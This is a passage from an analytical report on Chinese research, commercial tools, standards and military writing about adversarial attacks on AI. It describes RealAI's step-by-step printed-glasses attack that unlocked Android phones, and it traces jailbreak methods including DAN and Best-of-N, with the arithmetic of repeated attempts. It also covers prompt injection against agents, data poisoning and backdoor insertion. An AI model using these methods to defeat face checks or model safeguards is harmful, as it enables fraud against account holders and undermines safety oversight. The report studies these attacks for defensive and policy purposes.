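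The researchers work at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Singapore Management University. They acknowledge funding mainly from Chinese civilian sources, along with Singapore's National Research Foundation and Cyber Security Agency. They tested the attack only on games and simple navigation tasks.

### Command agents and jammers

StarCraft is a limited substitute for military command decisions. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* that military wargames differ from the usual test games because the two sides face different decisions, chance plays a more realistic part and the decisions carry high risks. An agent may lose a wargame because of a poor decision or bad luck, so testers need many runs with and without an adversarial attack to measure its effect.

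Chinese work on wargames rarely tests a learning agent against an attacker. *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022) uses a wargame to study the effects of adversarial examples, but no learning agent takes part. *Large Language Models in Wargaming* (Chen and Chu, 2024), from a research center of China's aviation industry, proposes using language models because traditional AI adapts poorly to unforeseen developments. An opponent might attack such a model with misleading text, which none of the numerical tests above would cover.

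An American study, *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, 2024), comes closer to testing a command agent. It simulates a battle in which an agent directs a blue force against a red one, and an adversary alters battlefield reports before they reach the agent. Even small changes reduced the performance of agents trained with ordinary methods. The study covers both an attacking and a defending mission, and examines from a military point of view how the agent's plan changed. A commander could learn more from that analysis than from a win rate, because two plans may fail for very different reasons.

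*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Beijing Institute of Technology, presents a black-box attack on an agent that decides how to jam. In electronic warfare, such an agent may belong to the enemy, and the attack is meant to protect the jammer's target by making the jammer choose badly. This has a more direct military use than the StarCraft tests because the jammer has to observe the target's signals to respond to them, and the target controls those signals.

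In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, 張 urges Taiwan's navy to use polluted data and tactical deception against the PLA's AI wargaming systems. This is one author's proposal and doesn't establish that those systems are vulnerable.

### What a simulated defeat predicts

An attack that defeats an agent in a simulator shows that the policy has a weakness there. To exploit that weakness against a real aircraft, an opponent needs a way to alter the agent's inputs. In the missile example, delaying the radar echo by about two millionths of a second would make the reading 294 meters too long. A missile with a suitable jammer might produce such a delay, but the aircraft's tracking software would probably check each reading against earlier ones and other sensors. No equally simple method exists for changing every number that every member of a team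 observes, as MARLSafe does.

An opponent that exploits the agent through its own maneuvers needs no access to the agent's inputs, which makes this the most realistic attack on a finished agent. The attack is difficult because the opponent has to practice against the agent. In *FightLadder*, the opponent could play against the frozen agent for as long as its own play kept improving. An air force can't do that with an enemy's aircraft unless it captures the software or builds a good imitation from recordings. The StarCraft and football results show that imitation can work in games, where the attacker has plenty of examples to copy, but they give little indication of how many recorded flights an attacker would need to imitate a combat aircraft.

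Simulators also leave out much of what makes real decisions difficult. Kong and colleagues model an aircraft as a moving point, which is reasonable for studying maneuvers but ignores effects that may matter when an agent flies the aircraft close to its limits. A real aircraft might fail where the simulated one succeeded, even without an attack. Success in a simulator is therefore weaker evidence that an agent is safe than failure is that it is unsafe.

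When Guo and colleagues replayed the games with false observations, the agents seemed to fight normally but lost. In a headquarters, a commander could reject an agent's advice, which should prevent some obvious mistakes. But if the agent gave a series of similarly plausible orders, the commander might have no reason to intervene until the battle was already going badly.

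## Company tools: RealAI, Baidu, Huawei and others

Several Chinese companies sell or give away software that attacks AI models to test them. The main users are organizations that already depend on a model, such as banks that identify customers by their faces. RealAI (瑞莱智慧), which worked with Tsinghua on ARES, is the closest to the research described so far, and its products reflect the market's shift from face recognition to language models.

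### RealAI and the printed glasses

Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence backed the founding of RealAI in July 2018, according to a company recruitment notice (RealAI, 2025). The company's early platform followed the ideas of Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua academician who called for a "third generation" of AI in response to growing security problems. China Daily (2021) lists the platform's functions as attacks on AI models, defenses against such attacks, deepfake detection, and privacy computing, which lets organizations analyze data without exposing it.

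RealAI's best-known test used a pair of glasses. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reported it in January 2021 and described how it worked:

1. The team obtained a photo of the phone's owner.
2. An algorithm used the photo to generate a pattern for the area around the eyes.
3. The team printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it to a glasses frame.
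4. A tester put on the glasses and looked at the phone.

The team tried to unlock 20 phones. It succeeded within 15 minutes on all 19 Android phones but failed on the iPhone 11. The Android phones came from the top five Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. The team also passed the face checks in some government and financial apps and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

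A face recognition system usually turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list stored for the owner. It accepts the face if the two lists are similar enough. An impersonation attack therefore looks for the pattern p that makes the attacker's face x most resemble the owner's face t:

max over p of similarity( f(x + p), f(t) )

Here f is the network, and p may change only the area that the glasses cover. Suppose a phone accepts any similarity above 0.6, and the attacker's bare face scores 0.1. The pattern has to raise the score above 0.6, but it doesn't have to make the attacker look like the owner to a person. RealAI probably designed its pattern on its own face recognition models and relied on the attack transferring to the phones' models, since phone makers don't normally share theirs.

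The demonstration is good evidence that such attacks can work on finished products whose design the attacker doesn't know. But the 19 phones could represent only a handful of independent successes, because phones from one brand may share a recognition model. Kang also doesn't report the number of attempts per phone or any result for a simpler disguise, such as glasses with an unaltered photo of the owner's eyes. Comparing the two disguises would show how much the optimization added.

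The iPhone probably resisted because it measures the shape of a face with projected infrared dots, and a flat print doesn't reproduce that shape. If so, a second kind of sensor protected the iPhone better than the Android phones' software protected them.

Banks often also use an anti-spoofing model to decide whether the face in front of the camera is live. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) tested a physical attack called AdvColor on complete systems of this kind without inside knowledge of them. The attack fooled the anti-spoofing model more than 96% of the time and the whole system 88% of the time. If both figures come from the same attempts, the recognition model stopped only about 8% of the attacks that got past the anti-spoofing model. The paper's survey suggests that visible, easy attacks threaten commercial systems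 more than subtle ones do, so a test that allows only tiny pixel changes would miss the more serious threat.

### What RealAI sells, and to whom

RealSafe, RealAI's testing product, is separate from the Tsinghua code library that once had the same name. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* explains that RealSafe automatically builds test cases designed to fool a model and checks how well the model holds up. This is a commercial version of ARES's basic procedure. A RealSafe score therefore means little without details of the attacks used. RealAI also sells defenses, so it has a commercial reason to find faults that its own products can fix, and a careful customer would ask someone else to test the repaired model.

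In its recruitment notice, RealAI names government, finance, education and public security technology as its markets. It claims hundreds of customers, including several national ministries and state-owned enterprises. It told Sixth Tone (*China Has a Problem With AI Fraud*) that its first products helped major banks, mobile networks and technology firms protect their face recognition from deepfakes.

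In 2024 the company began testing RealBelieve, a program that warns users about AI-generated content during video calls or while they browse. Co-founder Xiao Zihao told Sixth Tone that the launch of OpenAI's video generator Sora had prompted the move into consumer products. His team needed three months, mostly to shrink existing detection tools to run on an ordinary computer. Detecting deepfakes is a different task from resisting adversarial examples, although an attacker might use adversarial examples to fool a deepfake detector.

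RealAI has since put more effort into large language models. According to 北京青年报's *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), a newspaper profile of chief executive Tian Tian, the company has developed a "red-team" model that attacks the main large models on the market, and also works on defenses. The profile lists false answers, bias, data leaks and malicious instructions as problems the company hopes to address.

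In July 2026 RealAI completed two funding rounds worth several hundred million yuan in total, as 投中网 reported in *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026). The investors include a digital trade fund of the state-owned conglomerate China Merchants Group and a seed fund for Tsinghua alumni. RealAI plans to spend the money mainly on trustworthy large-model systems for critical business operations.

### Free toolkits from Baidu and Huawei

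Baidu and Huawei have both released open-source toolkits for robustness testing. Baidu's AdvBox generates adversarial examples for models written in several frameworks, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and Baidu's own PaddlePaddle. It also includes black-box attacks on cloud services, attacks on face recognition and a T-shirt pattern meant to hide the wearer from a detector. Its standard attacks, such as FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, are older than AutoAttack, and a model that withstands only these may still be easy to fool.

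MindSpore Armour, part of Huawei's MindSpore framework, includes attacks, adversarial training and evaluation measures such as noise tolerance. It also offers fuzz testing, which repeatedly alters inputs to find failures and can use neuron coverage as a guide.

Huawei's *AI安全白皮书*, a white paper on AI security, describes a wider set of threats, including altered inputs, poisoned data, backdoors, and attackers who steal a model or its data by sending the model many queries. The company proposes three levels of protection: defenses against known attacks, verification and other methods to make the model more robust, and safeguards in the surrounding system's architecture. Tests with adversarial examples mainly cover the first two levels. Architectural safeguards, such as a second sensor or a human check, require a test of the whole system.

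### From images to language models and agents

Newer company tools mostly test language models. Tencent's *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025) presents A.I.G, an open-source platform for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an opponent would. Its tests include jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Tencent traces general jailbreak methods from DAN (2023), which asks the model to play a character without rules, through Best-of-N (2024) to Echo Chamber and PROMISQROUTE (2025).

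Best-of-N shows why the number of attempts matters as much in these tests as it does in image tests. The attacker sends many slightly altered versions of a forbidden request and needs only one to work. If each version has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N versions succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 independent attempts and 95% after 300. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests may therefore fail against anyone who keeps trying, and a tester who sends each request only once would miss this.

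Other parts of an image test have no close equivalent in tests of language models. Text has no standard perturbation budget, since an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. A picture of a truck has a correct label, but someone has to judge whether a long answer is harmful. Testers often leave that judgment to another language model, whose errors then affect the score.

Attackers can also target agents, which use a language model to operate other software. In a technique known as prompt injection, they hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. A.I.G also scans the software around a model, including servers that connect it to outside tools. Tencent's cloud business and the security company Qi'anxin sell programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs. According to Defense One, Tencent's tools are meant to block prompt injection, tainted data and leaks, while Qi'anxin's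 can also simulate attacks.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the FlagSafe platform in May 2026 with Beihang, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes it as a collection of research projects on the security of large models. The projects cover red-team attacks, "blue-team" defenses and a "white-box" approach, which here means trying to explain how a model works inside, not a white-box attack. The platform has an institutional link to defense because Beihang is one of the Seven Sons, but the announcement describes no military purpose.

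Work on perception has continued alongside this shift, although less of it is commercial. Universities were still publishing new patterns for cars and thermal clothing in 2026. Among companies, demand seems to come mainly from face recognition. RealAI's 2025 notice gave preference to research candidates with experience in attacking and defending face recognition, even though they would mainly work on large models and AI safety. Its computer-vision engineers would work on algorithm security and on generating and detecting AI content. Ant Group, the company behind Alipay, developed ZOLOZ Deeper to stop people from using deepfakes to pass face checks.

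A military buyer would learn little from these products about how well a drone detects a painted vehicle. The FlagSafe projects and the jailbreak tests concern large models, and the face products deal with cooperative users at arm's length from a phone. AdvBox and MindSpore Armour are more relevant because they can attack image models, but the buyer would still have to supply military images and suitable detectors and run physical tests.

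### Do testing tools train attackers?

Defense One claims that tools from Tencent, Qi'anxin and RealAI, though marketed as defensive, also "sharpen tradecraft for pressuring an opponent's algorithms". The argument starts from the fact that testing a model's robustness and attacking it use the same algorithms. A tester who runs PGD on a network to measure its accuracy produces the same images an attacker would use against it.

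The two activities also developed together, and people trying to evaluate defenses properly invented some of the strongest attacks. In slides for *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, the Tsinghua group described this history as a series of attacks and defenses. One-step attacks led to adversarial training with FGSM, and then iterative attacks appeared. Defensive distillation came next, followed by Carlini and Wagner's optimization-based attacks. Defenders turned to randomization and denoising, and researchers responded with adaptive attacks.

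RealAI acknowledged part of this risk after the glasses test. The company said the core algorithm was hard to develop, but that the attack would become much easier if a malicious hacker published the algorithm.

Attacking an enemy's system takes more than knowing its algorithm, though. A company that tests its own detector has the parameters, labeled images and unlimited attempts that an army usually lacks. An army can't repeatedly query an enemy missile. Even on a phone, the 20,000 queries that ARES allows for one image would take nearly 28 hours at five seconds each, and the phone would normally require a passcode after a few failures.

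Huawei describes attacks as highly transferable between models. RealAI's results on 19 phones support that view, but attacks transfer weakly to adversarially trained networks and to newer detectors such as DINO and GLIP. The phone test was also easier than a military attack in one important way, because RealAI could buy every phone on the market and try again if a pattern failed.

The difference between attacking a known model and an unknown one would shrink if the enemy used a public model. Some developers release a language model's parameters, so an attacker can download the model and practice on it with a red-team tool. If an army adapted such a model for its own use, the changes might stop some attacks but not others. Military target recognition may be less exposed because it relies more on private images and special sensors, but it too may start from a public network.

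The claim also fits some functions better than others. Users practice finding weaknesses when they run software that generates attacks, but they learn much less about attack from a filter that blocks suspicious inputs, except perhaps what such filters tend to catch. Defense One puts both kinds of software in the same category.

### Evidence of military customers

Neither RealAI's description of its customers nor Defense One's article identifies a sale of these testing tools to the PLA. RealAI says it has served "several national ministries" but doesn't name them, so they may or may not include a defense customer. The state-owned China Merchants Group has invested in RealAI, but state ownership is common in Chinese finance, so the investment isn't evidence of a military contract.

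Defense One also describes companies whose products have a much clearer military use. JX Gauss advertises full-scale inflatable decoys of radar vehicles, with moving parts that an operator controls remotely. Huaqin Technology offers camouflage against radar, infrared and visible-light sensors. These products are meant to deceive someone else's sensors, while customers ordinarily use RealSafe on their own models. The advertising does not prove that either company has sold these products.

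Procurement notices could provide stronger evidence. *信息安全设备采购项目需求公示材料* (2025), a statement of requirements for information-security equipment from NUDT, a military university, lists ten items. They include three systems each for preventing tampering, masking sensitive data, stopping data leaks and auditing security, along with network monitoring and five incident-response rehearsals. The equipment must come from Chinese brands, and the supplier must provide on-site staff for at least a year. None of the ten items is a tool for testing AI models. A company such as Qi'anxin could therefore sell ordinary network security to a military customer without selling it any AI testing software. One notice also can't show what NUDT or the rest of the PLA bought elsewhere, and some military contracts are secret.

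US restrictions on Huawei and Tencent don't show that the PLA uses Huawei's MindSpore Armour or Tencent's A.I.G. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 over alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, which Tencent called a mistake.

A contract or award notice naming a robustness test, or a company's disclosure to investors, would be much better evidence. But the PLA could use much of this technology without buying anything. Anyone can download an open-source toolkit or reuse a published method, as the Army Engineering University's contest team did, and neither leaves a procurement record.

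## National standards and third-party testing

A company that tests its own model can choose easy attacks. A published standard could specify the attacks instead, and an outside laboratory could run the tests. Chinese organizations have issued several documents on AI security since 2020. The one that covers attacks in most detail comes from a society for command and control, and arms-industry institutes helped draft it. However, it leaves the attacks optional and sets no pass mark.

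### Who issues a standard and who must follow it

The letters at the start of a Chinese standard's number show its level and its force:

| Prefix | Level | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB | National | State regulators | Mandatory |
| GB/T | National | State regulators | Recommended |
| YD/T | Telecommunications industry | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Recommended |
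| DB11/T | Local (Beijing) | Beijing's market regulator | Recommended |
| T/ | Group | An association or learned society | Voluntary |

A recommended standard becomes binding when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. The armed forces have their own series of standards, so a civilian standard normally applies to a weapon only if the buyer asks for it.

MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) set the overall plan for standards on AI technology and its uses in industry. Institutes, universities and companies do most of the drafting. The China Electronics Standardization Institute is listed first among the drafters of *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), a white paper from the national committee for information-security standards. The other drafters include Tsinghua, Tencent, Huawei and the Beijing Institute of Computer Technology and Applications,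 which belongs to the state missile maker CASIC. The white paper's introduction lists the military among the fields where AI is increasingly important.

### The 2020 framework

In December 2020 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, published *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）*, a guide to AI security for companies. Wei Liang, Wei Wei and colleagues wrote it with RealAI, Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360 and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The drafting group included Dong Yinpeng, lead author on Tsinghua's ARES paper.

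The framework has five levels of capability, adapted from a 2015 model for ordinary network security:

1. **Architecture security:** the company builds protection into the system, for example through adversarial training.
2. **Passive defense:** it adds outside safeguards, such as a detector for adversarial examples.
3. **Active defense:** specialists monitor the system and respond to incidents.
4. **Threat intelligence:** the company collects information about new attacks and uses it to update its defenses.
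5. **Counterattack:** it traces attackers and takes legal action against them.

Wei and colleagues judged that existing technology could support only the first two levels.

Under the framework, a tester measures natural robustness by adding noise, blur, fog or frost to images, or by changing their position and brightness. The tester measures adversarial robustness by running attacks with a tool such as Google's Cleverhans, IBM's ART, Foolbox, Baidu's AdvBox or RealAI's RealSafe. Two of these tools come from companies that helped write the framework. The framework doesn't prescribe an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score, so a company could follow it by running FGSM once.

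The framework also describes third-party assessment, but only of whether an AI application complies with laws, regulations and ethical rules. The assessor may work independently or examine only the points that the company's own assessment left in doubt, in which case the company largely decides what the assessor sees.

Wei and colleagues list several standards that Chinese committees were drafting at the time. One telecommunications standard would set requirements and test methods for the adversarial robustness of face recognition systems, which RealAI showed to be vulnerable a month later with its printed glasses. Another draft, on the security of machine-learning algorithms, became a national standard.

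### National standards on algorithms

Public consultation on that draft closed on October 2, 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*. China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued the final version, GB/T 42888-2023, *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms*, in August 2023. It took effect in March 2024 and was still valid in December 2025. More than three years passed between the framework's mention of the draft and the date the standard took effect, in a field where new attacks appear every year.

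GB/T 42888 sets security requirements and assessment methods for algorithms and for services that use them. An assessment has five stages: preparation, planning, the assessment itself, results and a report. Algorithm providers can use the standard to assess themselves, and regulators can use it as a reference.

Two annexes that are binding within the standard cover online recommendation services, which use algorithms to generate content, push personalized items, rank and select items, search and filter, or make scheduling decisions. The standard's definition of machine learning is broad enough to include a drone's target detector, but the annexes cover a very different kind of product.

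GB/T 45225-2025, *人工智能 深度学习算法评估*, covers the evaluation of deep-learning algorithms. An earlier specification, AIOSS-01-2018, has almost the same title. For large models, the regulators issued GB/T 45288.2-2025, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分*. It groups its measures under understanding and generation, headings that describe a model's capabilities rather than its resistance to attack.

Local bodies are also issuing their own documents. The Sichuan cyberspace security association issued *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025) in November. *Technical specifications for security analysis of intelligent perception for unmanned platforms* (2025), a Beijing municipal draft on information security, is closer to military concerns because drones and driverless vehicles rely on such perception, but it is not a weapons standard.

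### A standard with arms-industry drafters

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control issued T/CICC 35012-2025, *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems*, in September 2025. Beihang is listed first among the 17 drafting organizations, which also include an ordnance-industry software testing center, two institutes of the state shipbuilding group, two aviation institutes and CETC's 10th institute. Others, such as an airline maintenance company, China Agricultural University and the University of Warwick in Britain, have no obvious military role.

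The standard defines adversarial robustness separately from robustness to noise and other disturbances. It describes several tests for it:

| Test | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Standard attacks | Runs FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack with a stated budget and number of steps, and adds changes in light, angle or visibility |
| Transfer | Trains a substitute model, attacks it and tries the results on the target |
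| Boundary | Searches for a small successful change using only the target's answers |
| Patch | Designs a printable patch in simulated scenes, then tries it on site |
| Sensor spoofing | Sends false signals to a sensor and measures missed detections, false detections and position errors |

For patches, testers must report the attack's success at different angles, at different distances and in different lighting, which would answer some of the doubts about the camouflage studies. The standard also covers mathematical proofs, using methods related to CROWN, that no attack within a given limit can succeed.

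T/CICC 35012 makes its adversarial attacks optional by introducing them with 可 ("may") instead of 应 ("shall"), the term Chinese standards use for requirements. The testing clause that uses 应 calls for cross-validation, which repeats a test on different parts of the data, and for noisy, missing or abnormal inputs, which don't have to come from an opponent. A supplier could therefore claim to have met every requirement without attacking its model.

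Some of the technical details are also wrong. The standard presents FGSM as a quick way to find the lower limit of a model's robustness, but stronger attacks pushed accuracy far lower in the ARES tests. Its formula for the average time between failures multiplies by 100%, although the result is in hours. A buyer who copied these clauses into a contract would have to correct them.

### Average scores and missing pass marks

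T/CICC 35012 includes two ways to combine the results of several tests. The first averages robust accuracy over J conditions:

mean robust accuracy = (1/J) Σ robust accuracy under condition j

The other, the "pass-all rate", counts only inputs the model gets right under every condition, much as Dong did in his thesis. A clause on adversarial training makes the mean over several attacks the final basis for acceptance.

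A mean rewards a supplier for adding easy attacks. ARES published results for three CIFAR-10 models under five attacks: FGSM, white-box BIM, transferred BIM, NES and NATTACK. Applying the standard's measures to those results gives:

| Model | Mean of all five | Mean of FGSM and transferred BIM | Highest possible pass-all rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.4% | 46.0% | 0% |
| ADP | 30.8% | 63.7% | 2.4% |
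| PGD-AT | 57.7% | 63.1% | 48.3% |

With only the two easier attacks, ADP narrowly beats PGD-AT, and even the undefended network averages 46%. The pass-all rate reveals the weakness of both ADP and the undefended network, because it can't exceed a model's lowest score in the set. Fog or sensor noise may also count as a condition, and good results in fog could raise a model's mean despite a very low score under attack.

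The standard sets no minimum for either measure and no minimum number of test images, so the buyer and supplier have to agree on the pass marks and the number of images. The number of images matters as much as the pass mark. If the pass mark is 60% and the model's true robust accuracy under the agreed attack is 55%, the model has about an 18% chance of passing a test on 100 random images by luck. If the supplier may try up to three times, with new images each time, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 45%. With 1,000 images, the chance of passing a single test is less than one in a thousand.

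### What a test report covers

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the China Software Testing Center are all linked to MIIT. The first two also help write standards for good practice, which gives them expertise as testers but some reason to defend those standards.

A laboratory's test results apply only to the version of the model it tested. Retraining a network or compressing it to run on a small computer may change every weight. T/CICC 35012 requires developers to record the version of the model and its training data, and to check that a compressed model still meets the acceptance threshold. It also calls for a new evaluation when the data change, performance falls or the system is used in a new setting. It does not list the publication of a stronger attack, which can invalidate an old score even if the model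 is unchanged.

The 2020 framework describes software that compares a model file with its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a certificate included the hash, a buyer could confirm that the delivered model was the one the laboratory had tested.

Wan, Zhao and colleagues at the China Software Testing Center attacked two programs that detect network intrusions, in *面向工业机器人系统的入侵检测系统的应用研究* (2024). The title refers to industrial robots, but the data come from a power system with generators and circuit breakers. The programs' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and reflect both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.93 and 0.87 on ordinary data to 0.67 and 0.66 on altered data.

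Wan and colleagues present a drop in performance as evidence that robustness improved, but the drop is evidence of weakness. They planned to retrain the programs on altered data, which might have made them more robust, but they report no scores for the retrained versions. A single article is a poor guide to the quality of the center's commercial work, but this one gives a buyer reason to ask for the raw results as well as the laboratory's conclusion.

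Competent laboratories could also get different results from the same attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns that many robustness tests use mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation, and can create a false sense of security. A useful certificate would therefore need to specify the attack code and its settings.

### A certificate in a military purchase

For a military buyer, a certificate under a general standard is mainly evidence that the supplier keeps records and has let someone examine its model. It is weak evidence that the model will resist an opponent, who will choose the most damaging attack and may not attack the model at all. The 2020 framework describes a hacking contest in which Wu Weixi used a small, cheap device to jam a self-driving car's radar. The car failed to recognize an obstacle and hit it. Even if an image model in that car had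 passed every adversarial test, the crash would still have happened.

T/CICC 35012 would be more useful because it includes adversarial patches and sensor spoofing. The buyer would have to make those tests compulsory, supply images from its own sensors, set a minimum pass-all rate and require a new test after each update. Realistic conditions may be the hardest part to arrange. Li Mohan and colleagues found that Chinese evaluation systems lack such conditions, and they call for realistic tests that others can repeat.

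The civilian documents in the bibliography of T/CICC 35012, the reliability standard, include GB/T 45225-2025 and the 2018 specification, but not GB/T 42888. T/CICC 35012 doesn't require users to apply any of the three, so a supplier can follow it without using GB/T 45225-2025, the national standard on evaluating deep learning. The same society issued companion standards on functional safety and testability in November 2025. Weapons makers helped draft the reliability standard, but it doesn't name a weapon or a military customer, and their involvement is not evidence that the PLA requires it.

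## Chinese military writing on attacking an enemy's AI

Standards such as T/CICC 35012 help developers protect models from attack, but some Chinese military authors write about making an enemy's models fail, which they call counter-AI operations (反人工智能作战). Adversarial examples are only one of the methods they discuss, often alongside decoys, jamming, poisoned training data and physical strikes.

### From a worry to a plan of attack

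PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, treated AI's weaknesses as a risk before it published proposals to exploit them. An essay in PLA Daily (2020) on the dangers of military AI warned that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data, and that armies routinely try to break into each other's systems.

A year later, PLA Daily (2021) used the Normandy landings of 1944 to explain how false data can mislead a planner. The Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. A program that estimated the landing site only from the share of flights would have given Calais a two-in-three chance. The essay predicted that this kind of deception would spread from people to machines, and urged officers to collect data from several sources and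 check it repeatedly.

Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie proposed exploiting this weakness in an enemy's AI in 关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战 ("Focusing on counter-AI operations in intelligentized warfare"), an essay published on page 7 of PLA Daily on May 20, 2025. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in the Asia Society newsletter *PLA Watch #5*, group it with other PLA Daily articles from that month on the military value of data. They report that Kang and Li expect opponents such as the United States to rely heavily on AI, and that they call for strategies to counter those opponents' algorithms and decision-making.

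The idea reappeared in 2026 in a Chinese military press article, which Liu of the South China Morning Post reported on in April. The article described uses for AI in cybersecurity, electronic warfare and fighting disinformation. It also suggested using AI to develop "anti-AI" strategies that would disrupt an opponent's kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it and checking the result.

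Chinascope, a website that summarizes Chinese media, reports that a People's Daily article of January 1, 2026, on AI in electronic warfare described opponents wasting firepower on decoys while the real forces exploit gaps in their defenses. The article recommended countering AI-powered electronic warfare with AI-generated decoys, rapid changes of radio frequency and backup communication links.

### Essays, studies and doctrine

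None of these articles is military doctrine. PLA Daily is an official newspaper, but in 2020 and 2021 its page 7 was a "military forum" with a column for contending views. Kang and Li's essay also appeared on page 7. Morris and colleagues give no rank or unit for either author. The essay's publication shows that the editors considered the subject suitable for discussion, but not that any commander has adopted the proposal.

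No Chinese law or white paper defines even the broader idea of "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), meaning war in which AI plays a central part, according to *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. The article reports that the term is thought to have entered official documents with China's 2019 defense white paper. It takes its definition from Li Minghai, a senior colonel and professor at China's National Defense University, who describes an integrated form of war that uses intelligent weapons and matching tactics on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. A professor at a military university probably has more influence on doctrine than a newspaper contributor, but Li's definition isn't official either.

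American newspapers carry similar proposals. Two months before Kang and Li's essay, a Defense News opinion article, *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), called for a doctrine of "AI counter measures". Its suggestions included polluting the data of Chinese language models, exploiting the biases of enemy leaders, using radio-frequency weapons against the computers, and giving American weapons ambiguous names so that a search for them would return irrelevant results. Neither this article nor a single essay in PLA Daily is proof of its country's policy.

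Research by military staff is better evidence of professional interest. In November 2025, Peter W. Singer of the think tank New America and Tye Graham wrote in Defense One about a 2024 study by PLA researchers. The study lists adversarial attacks among "soft-kill" techniques, which disable an AI system without destroying the equipment. The others are data pollution, backdoor insertion and "reversal", which probably means working backward from a model's outputs to its design or its data. Singer and Graham don't name the researchers or their institution, so it is unclear how close the researchers are to people who write doctrine or plan operations.

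### Data, algorithms and computing power

Singer and Graham also describe the scheme that PLA Daily published in May 2025, almost certainly Kang and Li's. It divides an enemy's AI into three targets:

- To attack the data, an army feeds in junk or corrupted examples, or changes how its vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Coatings and emitters may copy another vehicle's appearance and even the vibration of its engine.
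- To attack the algorithms, it uses crafted inputs and logical tricks that exploit a model's weak points. It may also interfere with the "reward" signals that guide a learning system, or send the system on fruitless searches.
- To attack the computing power, it strikes data centers and communication links, or floods the area with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers waste time on it.

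The scheme classifies methods by their target, so an adversarial example can fit under two headings. A painted pattern that makes a model mistake a tank for a bus changes the data a camera collects, but works by exploiting a fault in the algorithm. Interfering with rewards works only during training, as in Beihang's MARLSafe test, or against a system that keeps learning in the field.

PLA Daily argues that attacking all three targets at once is the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI. This makes some sense because defenses need computing power too. For example, a computer swamped with false signals might have to skip the extra layers of the radar defense from Shanghai and NUDT, leaving the main model less protected.

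But the attacks can also interfere with each other. A deception works only if the enemy's system keeps running and its users believe the results. Strong jamming could hide the pattern meant to mislead a radar, and a data center can't be fed false information after a missile destroys it. Commanders would need to choose between disabling the enemy's AI and making it give wrong answers. Neither Singer and Graham nor Morris and colleagues describe guidance on that choice.

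The difference between the methods also matters for testing:

| Method | What the attacker changes | Why the enemy's system fails | Does a test with adversarial examples measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An input, to exploit the model's errors | The model gets a real object wrong | Yes |
| Decoy | The scene, by adding a convincing copy | The copy resembles a real target | No |
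| Jamming | The signal, by adding noise or blocking it | Too little useful information reaches the model | No, unless the noise is designed to fool the model |
| Poisoned training data | The examples used in training | The model learns a false pattern or a hidden trigger | No |
| Physical strike | The computers or communication links | The model can't run or send its results | No |

A good inflatable gun might also fool a person looking at the same picture, so a detector that labels it a gun has not necessarily made the kind of error that an adversarial example causes. Adversarial training would probably help little, because the detector needs information that distinguishes the decoy from a real gun, such as heat from a recently fired barrel. Some methods are harder to classify. A coating that copies a truck's radar signature is a disguise, but it is also a physical adversarial attack if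 its designers meant it to fool a particular model.

### An adversarial example in the kill chain

The most detailed Chinese argument about adversarial examples in battle comes from the arms industry. In 2022 Chen Yuwei of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, a research body of the state aviation group AVIC, followed their possible effects through an entire attack. The six steps come from American targeting doctrine: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The time for the whole kill chain is the sum of the times for each step:

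T = T(find) + T(fix) + T(track) + T(target) + T(engage) + T(assess)

AI could shorten several of these steps by processing data faster than people can. Chen expects adversarial examples to cancel that advantage:

| Step | Possible use of AI | Effect that Chen expects |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Choose search areas and nominate possible targets | Wrong conclusions about where to send sensors |
| Fix | Classify and identify a target | No accurate plan, because the target's identity is wrong |
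| Track | No significant use | No direct effect, but altered data pass to later steps |
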